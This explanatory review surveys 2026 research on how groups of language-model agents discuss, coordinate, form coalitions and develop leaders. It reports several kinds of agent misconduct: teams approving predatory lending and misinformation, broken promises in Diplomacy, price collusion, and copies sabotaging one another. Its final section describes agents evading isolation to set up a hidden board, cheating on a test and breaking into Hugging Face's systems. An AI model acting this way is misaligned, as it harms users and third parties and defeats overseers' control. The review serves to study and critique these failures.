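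Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use a simple model to explain why discussion rescues some groups and not others. Each agent has a private answer and makes a public statement. If the majority disagrees with it, the agent states the majority's answer anyway with probability c, the withholding rate. Having done so, it also adopts that answer privately with probability a. If agents voice their dissent instead, others may reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this leads them to the right answer. When nearly everyone starts out wrong, the number of agents with the right answer is multiplied each round by

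1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The correct minority grows if this is above 1, which happens when the withholding rate c is below γ / (γ + a). If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. The minority then grows by 16% per round at a withholding rate of 0.4, but at 0.7 it shrinks by 17% per round and the group stays wrong.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on tasks where each agent held different clues. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. As predicted, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above the limit. Forcing agents to withhold every time almost eliminated the gain. Preventing withholding helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three models in that test already gave the same answer in public and in private.

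Models gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private as well, and they favoured sharing clues that supported their own answer. Soffer and colleagues, however, found that reasoning halved conformity, so the effect of reasoning seems to depend on the task.

An agent counts as withholding if its last private answer differed from the majority's and its next statement matches the majority's. This definition also includes agents that the others had persuaded, so the term "withholding" is slightly too strong.

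### Holding an assigned position

Developers often try to make agents disagree by assigning them opposing positions, for example by telling one to argue for the environment and another for jobs. In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Song and Wang (2026) tested how well such positions last by simulating a community of 30 GPT-4o agents facing a plan for a waste incinerator. Ten agents were environmental advocates, ten supported economic growth and ten were neutral. A human researcher joined as a new resident and argued for one side, using either facts or emotional appeals.

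Factual arguments for the environment moved nine of the ten neutral residents to the environmental side, and some supporters of growth also softened their position. Factual arguments for growth had little effect on the neutral residents or the environmental advocates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model's own leanings can override the identity given in its prompt.

They then repeated the experiment with three other models. Agents gave their final positions on a scale from 1 (economic growth) to 7 (environmental protection), and the researchers measured how far, on average, these were from the assigned positions. The ranges below cover the four kinds of persuasion.

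| Model | Average movement from assigned position | Average trust in the researcher, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1–0.2 | 3.7–3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9–1.3 | 3.8–5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2–1.9 | 4.9–5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9–2.1 | 6.8–7.0 |

Whether an agent keeps its assigned position depends heavily on the model. Gemini agents hardly moved, while Llama agents moved by about two points. The average final position was on the environmental side of the midpoint for every model, even after arguments for growth. This supports the claim that the models share a leaning.

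The 90% figure calls for more caution because it is based on ten agents, whose role description made them more open to influence from neighbours than the other agents were. The study also had no comparison community without a persuader, so some of the agents might have changed position after talking among themselves even without one.

In response to emotional appeals for growth, 40% of GPT-4o agents moved by at least a point although they rated their trust in the researcher at 3 or lower. Zhang and colleagues say that smaller models, by contrast, change position only when they trust the speaker. But a few Qwen agents did change position without trust, and Llama agents trusted the researcher almost completely, so hardly any could have qualified as distrustful.

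### Problems that no agent raises

In a debate, every agent is asked for an opinion, but when a team divides up a job, an agent may notice a problem outside its share of the work, or never look for one. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethical behaviour. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers drew these cases from enforcement actions by US agencies over issues such as discriminatory lending and emissions fraud. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

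With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. One client, a bank, wanted more profit from lending and pointed out that low-income and minority customers brought in the most revenue. A single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and proposed financial education and transparent fees, scoring 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team proposed targeting low-income postcodes with loans designed for repeated refinancing, and scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business. When some members of the team raised ethical concerns, it added a plan to document its compliance but kept the strategy.

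Refusals explain only part of the difference. On the 7-point ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams, and 2.27 points higher when the researchers excluded all refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals from 0 to 1 also preferred those from single agents, giving them an average of 0.72, compared with 0.38 for those from teams.

The transcripts suggest how objections came to be ignored or never raised. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders off later emails. In the software team, one agent devised a strategy that would recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced algorithm, but approved the request without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers generally ran the existing tests and gave their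 approval.

The problem was much smaller in some other models. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two GPT models. However, GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone, so a small gap doesn't always mean that a team behaves ethically.

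### Diffusion of responsibility

Several of the same researchers looked for the cause in a follow-up, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026). They suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders to emergencies. The researchers gave the two software tasks to five Claude models, working either as a single coder or as a team of one project manager and eight coders.

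In the sepsis task, the system had to catch at least 95% of cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the system had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, which exceeded the total budget of $100,000. The agents therefore had to decide which goal to sacrifice. A higher safety score showed only that they had given more priority to catching cases, since treating everyone would have earned a perfect score.

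The share of cases caught by teams of Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. These results would not have let a developer predict those on the news recommender, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

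To measure diffusion of responsibility, another model read every agent's transcript. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished system on real data and whether any had noticed that the system was missing sick patients. If an agent had noticed, the model recorded whether an agent tried to fix the problem, said that someone else should, argued that it didn't need fixing, or did nothing. The model had to quote evidence for each label, but it had access to the run's final result, which could have influenced its judgment.

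A team was credited with testing, noticing or fixing if any one of its nine agents did so, which should have favoured the teams. Mythos Preview teams nevertheless tested and noticed harm less often than the single agent, and were less likely to attempt a fix once they had noticed it. Across the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24.1 points higher for single agents than for teams. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 3.9 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap. The researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, so this does not prove that they caused it.

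The same behaviours account for much less of the gap on the news recommender task, only 16%. Teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs there, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. Mutual review did not reliably help, even when they told reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. The table shows the average gain in safety score, in percentage points, from the more promising changes. For the recommender, the score is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

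| Change to the original team | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. On the sepsis task, appointing one raised the score by 79 points for Mythos Preview but had no effect for Opus 4.1. On the recommender, it had almost no effect on average. The document, in which the project manager set out safety requirements before dividing up the work, seems to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious, but it did not lead them to test more. Using both was the most reliable option, although on the recommender this closed only about two-thirds of the gap.

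In the consultancy tasks, adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1 teams above that of the single agent. The ethics lead had explicit authority over the other agents, unlike the teammates whose emails went unanswered in the teams Shen and colleagues studied.

Developers usually want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that an agent that freely edits other agents' work can also cause harm. Appointing one agent as safety lead addresses this by making the whole system part of that agent's task. But the team then depends on the lead's judgment, and the researchers did not test a mistaken or malicious lead.

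## Coalitions in games and negotiations

The teams described so far had a shared job. In many games and negotiations, each agent has its own goal and needs allies to reach it, so it has to choose whom to join. A coalition is a subset of agents that act together towards a shared end. Game theorists have a simple model of how coalitions form and why some can't last.

### When no grouping is stable

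In a hedonic game, each agent ranks the groups it could belong to, including being alone, based only on who is in them. A partition assigns each agent to exactly one group. It is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by moving to another group or going alone.

Suppose that three agents have these preferences:

| Agent | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AB | AC | Alone | ABC |
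| B | BC | AB | Alone | ABC |
| C | AC | BC | Alone | ABC |

There are only five possible partitions, and in each of them somebody wants to move:

- If all three are alone, A gains by joining B.
- If A and B are together, B leaves to join C.
- If B and C are together, C leaves to join A.
- If A and C are together, A leaves to join B.
- If all three are together, each would rather be alone.

No partition is stable, and the three pairs replace one another in an endless cycle. Requiring the consent of the agent being joined wouldn't stop the cycle, because that agent is always alone and prefers any pair to staying alone. Agents with steady preferences can therefore change partners constantly, so such changes don't prove that agents are erratic.

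### Language models choosing their groups

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had six agents play a hedonic game. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. They formed groups to answer questions, and each had a score for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The members of a group shared its value equally:

value = average of the group's best score in each skill − 0.15 × (number of members)^1.3

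A new member helps if it is strong where the group is weak, but every member adds to the cost of coordination.

In each round, the agents saw the current partition and said whether they would prefer another group. One agent could then move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. With the researchers' own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, an agent listed the members' skills, looked for gaps and overlaps, estimated how well each group would do, considered the overhead of coordination and then stated a preference. Each condition had 400 episodes. In the table, consistency is how often an agent gave the same preference when asked again.

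| Condition | Stable partitions | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | – |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Each agent takes the best immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

With Coalition-of-Thought, the share of stable partitions fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

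These figures overstate stability, because the researchers checked it by asking the models whether they wanted to move rather than by comparing payoffs. Under the formula and the published skill scores, each agent earns between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in any pair and less in a larger group. The only Nash-stable partition is therefore the one in which all six agents are alone. Yet the groups had 2.1 members on average, so many of the partitions counted as stable were not. The 73.2% is evidence that a structured prompt makes models give settled answers about their groups, but not that they choose good ones. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistency matters more for stability than good judgment does, but both consistency and stability were measured from the models' stated preferences, so they would tend to rise together anyway.

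The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, a stable partition exists and can be found quickly. One assumption is that agents can reliably tell better groups from worse ones. Specifically, the proof requires ε < δ/2, where δ is the smallest difference between the payoffs of two groups and ε is the difference below which an agent's choices become unreliable. In the experiment, δ/2 was about 0.04 and ε was between 0.14 and 0.22, so the guarantee does not apply to these models.

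Another assumption is that any move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all the groups. Guo and colleagues give a counterexample in which a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak one earns 0.25 alone, and together they earn about 0.32 each. The weak agent always gains by joining and the strong one always gains by leaving, so even two agents may lack a stable partition.

A second theorem allows for unreliable agents and gives a minimum chance of stability. For this experiment, that minimum is 0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90, or about 35%. The first two factors cover five difficult decisions and ten easy ones. The 0.90 is the share of consistent episodes that actually became stable, so the bound partly relies on the result it is supposed to predict. Using the theory's minimum of 0.38 for that factor would lower the bound to about 15%.

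### Simulated talks to form a government

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. The agents represented the three parties that went on to govern: the nationalist N-VA, the centrist CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

Models trained to be agreeable make poor partisans, so the researchers trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 27B for each party. They trained each model first to answer questions in its party's voice, and then to prefer the party's answer to a neutral or opposing one. During the talks, each agent could also retrieve passages from its party's manifesto. The N-VA model served as formateur, the person who leads coalition talks in Belgium, with instructions to act as a neutral broker. It drafted an agreement and revised it over four rounds. The researchers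 repeated the process for 22 policy areas and ran the whole simulation three times.

Another model then compared the provisions with the agreement the parties actually adopted. On average, 9.9% matched fully, 35.9% matched partly and 54.2% were absent. In education, 75% matched at least partly, but in finance and budget only 28% did. Many of the absent provisions contained invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national product on education. Of the provisions with no source in the manifestos or the agents' opening statements, 75% were absent from the real agreement, compared with 47% of those taken intact from a manifesto.

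The 45.8% match rate is hard to judge. The real parties negotiated from the same manifestos, so a list of manifesto promises alone would also have matched the agreement to some extent. Van Mulders and colleagues don't report how well such a list would match. Of the provisions that combined several parties' proposals, 59% matched at least partly, compared with 53% of those taken intact from one manifesto, which is a slight sign that the simulated talks added something. But Gemma's training data may have included the 2019 agreement, and no human expert checked the labels.

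The researchers also measured each party's influence by how much of its manifesto survived. N-VA's share was 40.0%, CD&V's 31.8% and Open Vld's 28.2%, a more even split than that of the coalition's seats (50%, 27% and 23%). The formateur, which brokered the talks, had a large effect on such results. In early tests, a formateur without party training favoured moderate parties even when it was told how much voting power each party had.

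The researchers chose the three partners in advance, so the simulation is evidence about what a coalition might agree on, but not about whether the agents would have chosen one another.

### Alliances and betrayal

In Diplomacy, a board game set in the years before the First World War, seven players control European powers and choose their own allies. They negotiate, often in private, and then all submit their moves at the same time. The rules don't require players to keep their promises.

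In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose models play the board game Diplomacy without special training. The tested model always played France, against six copies of a small model. For four models, GPT-4o identified the promises in France's messages over eight games and checked whether the next set of orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, but the rates depended heavily on what the model had promised.

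| Model | Not to interfere | Not to attack | To attack together | To support another's unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that demand little of them and break those that limit their freedom. Poor play may be just as important a cause. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, but to support an ally it has to write a valid order. The game rejected 6% to 14% of all orders, and support orders were often invalid. GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so some of the broken promises it recorded were probably mistakes in play.

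Models broke promises to their neighbours more often than promises to distant powers. Neighbours are natural allies early in the game and rivals later. As they gained territory, all the models except Claude Opus 4 increasingly rated the other players as enemies.

Good relations may also lower an agent's score. OpenAI's o3 stayed on friendly terms with other players even when it had a large army. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 with negotiation, but significantly higher than Kimi K2 when the researchers removed negotiation. They suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies, though they did not test this directly.

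Checking each promise against the next set of orders can't show how long alliances last. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player describes the different style of Diplodocus, an earlier system trained for a version of the game without messages. Playing Germany, Diplodocus built a navy instead of the usual army and committed itself fully to one alliance. The player borrowed some of these ideas but was uncomfortable with how much commitment the full opening required.

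An elimination game limits every alliance, because only one player can win. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game based on the television show *Survivor*, in which seven models with anonymous names talk privately in pairs, make speeches and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists, so a player who has betrayed too many others may lose.

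Across 999 games with 49 models, voters were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own developer. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, but only the OpenAI effect was statistically significant on its own. Soffer and colleagues had told their models which family each peer belonged to, whereas Murphy's players had no labels. Murphy's voters may have recognised a familiar style, or been persuaded by arguments like those they would have made themselves. The analysis covers only the final vote, so it doesn't show whether these voters and finalists had been allies earlier in the game.

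In social deduction games, the rules assign players to sides, and the players have to work out who is on theirs. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 games in which three players received the same word and a fourth, the impostor, received a related one. The players described their words, then voted on who the impostor was. Impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the model. Players who were more central in the voting network were also more effective in coalitions, with a correlation of about 0.87. We would expect a close relationship, because a coalition in this game consists largely of players voting the same way.

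### One agent for each user

Outside games, agents may need to cooperate because their users share something. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each agent served one user. Their 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for adding code to a software release, a clinic's full calendar, and group orders or bookings. The users could never all get everything they wanted, but useful compromises were possible.

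The table gives results for teams whose agents could message one another. The first two rows show results as a percentage of the best achievable value. The clinic row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
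| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did.

The share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a group can score well even when its agents do things that individual users would object to.

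Timing also caused problems. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached its context in only 47% to 67% of runs. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of the Opus 5 cases and 62% of the Sonnet 5 cases succeeded, compared with 46% and 30% when they reran the cases without the block.

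Other remedies worked in particular settings. On the computing budget, teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator once they had a team lead told to rank jobs by value. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams to 95% and Sonnet 5 teams to 92%. Paliskara and colleagues tested these instructions only on the teams, so they might have helped a coordinator too.

Much of the coordinator's advantage comes from having every request in one place, and it has no divided loyalties. The score also measures the group's outcome, so a coordinator can do well by dropping the least valuable jobs, even though the users who submitted them might have preferred agents of their own.

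### Skill, rules and disposition

Diplomacy rewards alliances, so an agent that finds allies in the game shows skill, but this is weak evidence that it would seek allies elsewhere. One way to distinguish this skill from a general tendency to seek allies is to test the same model under different rules.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared majority and unanimous voting among three GPT-4.1 agents, each representing a group and trying to maximise its payoff. One agent made the final offer and all three voted. In games where their interests conflicted, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and every one left one group worse off than no deal. When the vote had to be unanimous, only 2 of 24 offers passed, and both benefited everyone. With the same model and payoffs, the agents formed far more two-against-one coalitions under majority rule than under unanimity.

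Most of the games that required unanimous agreement ended in deadlock, and a second experiment with Qwen3-Next-80B suggests that this was due in large part to poor reasoning rather than hostility to compromise. In one game, the three groups would receive 41, 42 and 42 points without a deal. The second agent asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first agent instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which the second vetoed, so the first got only 41. Another available plan would have given the first agent 57 and still left everybody better off than with no deal.

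Showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of successful deals from 6 to 31 out of 60. A proposer that simply wanted to exclude someone would have had little reason to respond to this count. Even so, 31 is about what choosing plans at random would have achieved, since half of the plans benefited everyone.

Refusing to cooperate can also be good play. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player war game, models accepted only 1 of 14 peace offers and 3 of 46 ceasefires. Peace ended the match with one point for each player, while a win was worth three. If a loss is worth nothing, a player should refuse peace whenever it thinks its chance of winning is better than one in three. The game also had no third player to ally against.

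Prompts can change how a model plays as much as rules can. When Duffy and colleagues told Mistral Small that holding a position never wins, the share of hold orders among its moves fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. An observer who saw only the games played with this prompt might have concluded that the model was naturally aggressive.

Models and people may cooperate differently even when their results are similar. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* gave both the same starting positions in a multiplayer trading game.

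In that 2025 experiment, language models achieved a surplus of 62% and people 59%, but GPT-4o agents used substantially different strategies from the human players. Alliances that no rule requires and no payoff rewards would be better evidence that agents are disposed to form coalitions.

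## Leaders, factions and loyalties that agents form unprompted

Some researchers place agents in an open-ended world, or give them a broad task, and look for leaders and groups that the rules don't require. Even in these studies, the prompts contribute to the leaders and groups that form, so the behaviour is not entirely unprompted.

### Simulated worlds

*TerraLingua* begins with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents get energy from food, and they die when it runs out or after 100 steps. They can give energy to a neighbour or take it from one, have offspring, message nearby agents and leave written notes for any agent that passes. The researchers supply no institutions, so any organisation has to come from the agents.

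Agents helped one another more often than they fought. They shared energy, announced joint projects and wrote guides that assigned tasks to particular members. Late in one run, agents left notes ordering everyone to report to a "command hub" and threatening those who stayed away. About 60 steps later, agents declared independence in other notes, and later still, one threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. The notes record only claims to authority and are not evidence that anyone obeyed, even though they read like a leadership facing a rebellion.

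The researchers grouped agents by adding up the contacts between them. On average, 41% of a group's members read a note written within it, compared with 6% of outsiders, which the researchers take as a sign of shared group memory. But note exchanges counted heavily in defining the groups. An agent could also read a note only by holding it or standing on its square, so neighbours would have read the same notes even without any loyalty to a group.

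Aggression and displays of dominance were most common where food was plentiful. One agent took 20 units of energy from another and announced that it would continue "to assert dominance in the area". These agents also had a longer memory, but groups with the same memory and scarce food displayed less dominance, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that agents with enough to eat needed one another less.

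The prompts also contributed to this by giving each agent a score on several personality traits, including dominance, which the researchers added to offset the models' tendency to cooperate. An agent with a high dominance score that "asserts dominance" may be playing the character it was given.

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the social order that the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong described in rural society. In his account, each person is surrounded by circles of obligation, strongest for close kin and weaker further out. The researchers simulated a village of 18 agents for 30 rounds, with two families of six and six agents without family. In each round, the program grouped agents by how close they felt to one another. The agents in each group proposed how to divide the work, and then each decided for itself what to do.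 No agent held an office, so the researchers measured an agent's authority by how often others adopted its proposals.

Authority went mainly to agents that made many proposals. A statistical model that included the number of proposals explained about 70% of the variation in authority, while one based on earnings, family and social identity explained about 11%. Some of this is built into the measure, because other agents can't follow an agent that proposes nothing. Still, the pattern resembles a familiar way that people become leaders, by repeatedly suggesting what the group should do.

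The evidence that authority came from relationships is much weaker. When all the agents had the same skills, a stronger social identity was associated with more authority only among family members. This link disappeared when the families had different skills. In a separate analysis of three models, the link was weak for GPT-4o-mini and absent for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The two families kept apart, with only 6.9% of proposals going from one to the other, compared with more than 20% if proposals had been spread evenly. But the researchers had created the families, and agents discussed work only within groups the program had assigned.

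The agents also had instructions to judge one another's power and status. When the researchers removed the steps dealing with emotion, ethics and identity, average authority fell by 39% with Gemini. They report a 70% fall for each of the other two models, but the published figures for those two are identical on every numerical measure in the comparison, which suggests a copying error. The hierarchy therefore depended at least partly on prompts that made agents think about status.

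In some studies, the groups come from the program rather than the agents. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, describes seven very small language models that compete for a limited resource and split into "tribes", usually two groups of three and a loner. Each model only predicts how many others will try to use the resource. Separate code keeps a loyalty score for each agent and moves the agent to another tribe when its score falls too low. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups by themselves.

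### Roles and teams

People who work together often settle into roles without anyone assigning them. El Kandoussi (2026), in *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, looked for the same behaviour among agents in 208 group chats about planning a delivery app or a festival. The main version of the study used seven different models, and the prompt gave each agent only its own nickname and the others' nicknames. Two other models labelled the 13,786 messages for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and making technical proposals.

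El Kandoussi compared the agents' mixes of behaviour on a scale where 1 means that two agents behaved in the same proportions.

| Group | Average similarity between agents |
|---|---|
| Seven different models | 0.56 |
| Different models, shown one another's real names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Different models, no prompt about the group | 0.89 |

The models differed significantly in how often they led, agreed and made technical proposals. But copies of one model behaved much alike, so the variety in mixed groups may come mostly from each model's usual style. If agents were dividing up roles among themselves, the copies should have come to behave differently too. The comparison used copies of only one model, and copies of another might differ more from each other.

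El Kandoussi also ran each agent alone, and the share of messages with any of the labelled behaviours fell from 64.3% to 4.2%. Most of that fall was inevitable, because an agent with nobody to talk to can hardly agree with anyone or lead them. The result is therefore weak evidence for El Kandoussi's claim that the roles emerge from interaction.

The eighth member of each group was a retired model, so each of its turns produced only an error message. In the main version, agents reacted to its absence in only six of 21 chats, although El Kandoussi argues that teams make up for a missing colleague without being told to. In eight of the 13 reactions, agents only noted the absence. They took over the missing agent's work in two and reassigned it in three. The labelling was cautious and may have missed some cases, but developers should not rely on agents to cover for a missing one.

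Copies of one model can specialise when they have more time and a way to coordinate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 Claude agents that received the same prompt and shared a forum while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. They were compared with agents working separately, and in the code that both had searched, the group found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so self-organising mainly led the agents to look in different places.

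Anthropic also tested whether it matters who decides on a team's structure. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. One prompt told them to form teams, another specified which teams to form, and a third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, but all the games were bad, so the experiment could not have revealed much benefit from a better structure.

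The model mattered far more than the prompt, and calling an agent the chief executive did not give the group the habits it needed to work together. A group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few of these became part of the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted.

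### Loyalty to a side

An agent that knows its teammates may start to favour them. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated social network of 50 agents. Some had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag, while the rest acted as ordinary users. In one version, the campaigners knew only their goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they held a private strategy session every five steps, and a separate agent turned their suggestions into a shared plan. Each version ran ten times on Llama 3.3 70B.

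| Measure | Goal only | Teammates known | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Share of possible links between teammates in use | 75% | 90% | 87% |
| Similarity of campaigners' posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what campaigners reposted | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |

Orlando and colleagues conclude that knowing one's teammates can be almost as effective as planning together. This was true of whom the agents supported, but a list of teammates gave less than half the improvement that strategy sessions did in what the agents said and reposted. Without discussion, agents boosted their teammates' posts but agreed much less well on a message.

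The agents were given the campaign's goal but were not told to support one another. One agent explained that it wanted to repost a message because several teammates had already engaged with it. Even when agents knew only the goal, 83% of their reposts were of fellow campaigners' posts. They probably recognised one another's posts by the hashtag, which only campaigners knew at the start.

Agents can also act together when each is told to pursue its own interests. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, three to eight sellers each tried to maximise their own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices by watching the public listings. Both behaviours are profitable, so they are better evidence of profit-seeking than of loyalty.

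Copies of the same model do not always cooperate. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three copies of one model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that their rivals were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking out the rest or with no settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one side had won by force. In many truces, agents apologised, cleaned up the damage and asked for a human to decide.

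*Dark Triad and Seven Deadly Sins* (2026) describes similar conflicts in simulated workplaces. Models formed coalitions, took credit for colleagues' work and issued ultimatums without being instructed to coerce anyone. The same model refused to coerce others when its prompt emphasised ethics, but drew up complete plans to coerce them when the prompt encouraged deference.

### The message board of July 2026

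The largest known case arose in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found a way to communicate and set up a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened over the next few days. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and their largest joint project was an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face's systems.

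The board began when one agent asked for help with a task it believed was impossible. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Agents that discovered they had the same task often formed small teams. Most of the traffic was ordinary exchange. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages and asked for something in 19,000. The investigators classed only about 3,800 as coordination.

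Leadership passed from the founder to a newcomer about ten hours after the board began. The newcomer had the same task but a much larger budget, so it could run longer. The founder decided that this agent could take over the research and sent it a file of notes. The new coordinator reasoned that it should delegate instead of trying to handle everything itself, and then sent hundreds of assignments.

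While it was active, the coordinator sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Its influence was considerable, but other agents sent most of the assignments, and it did not lead the intrusion. An agent that made an important advance in the intrusion quickly became one of that project's main organisers.

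The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, VETO to block a proposal and STOP to call a halt, and they called the agent responsible for a piece of work its "owner". In one case, a shared file disappeared and its owner did not respond. A teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

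At other times the rules had little effect. One agent invited vetoes on a risky step, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. Another complained that someone had ignored its HOLD and changed its work.

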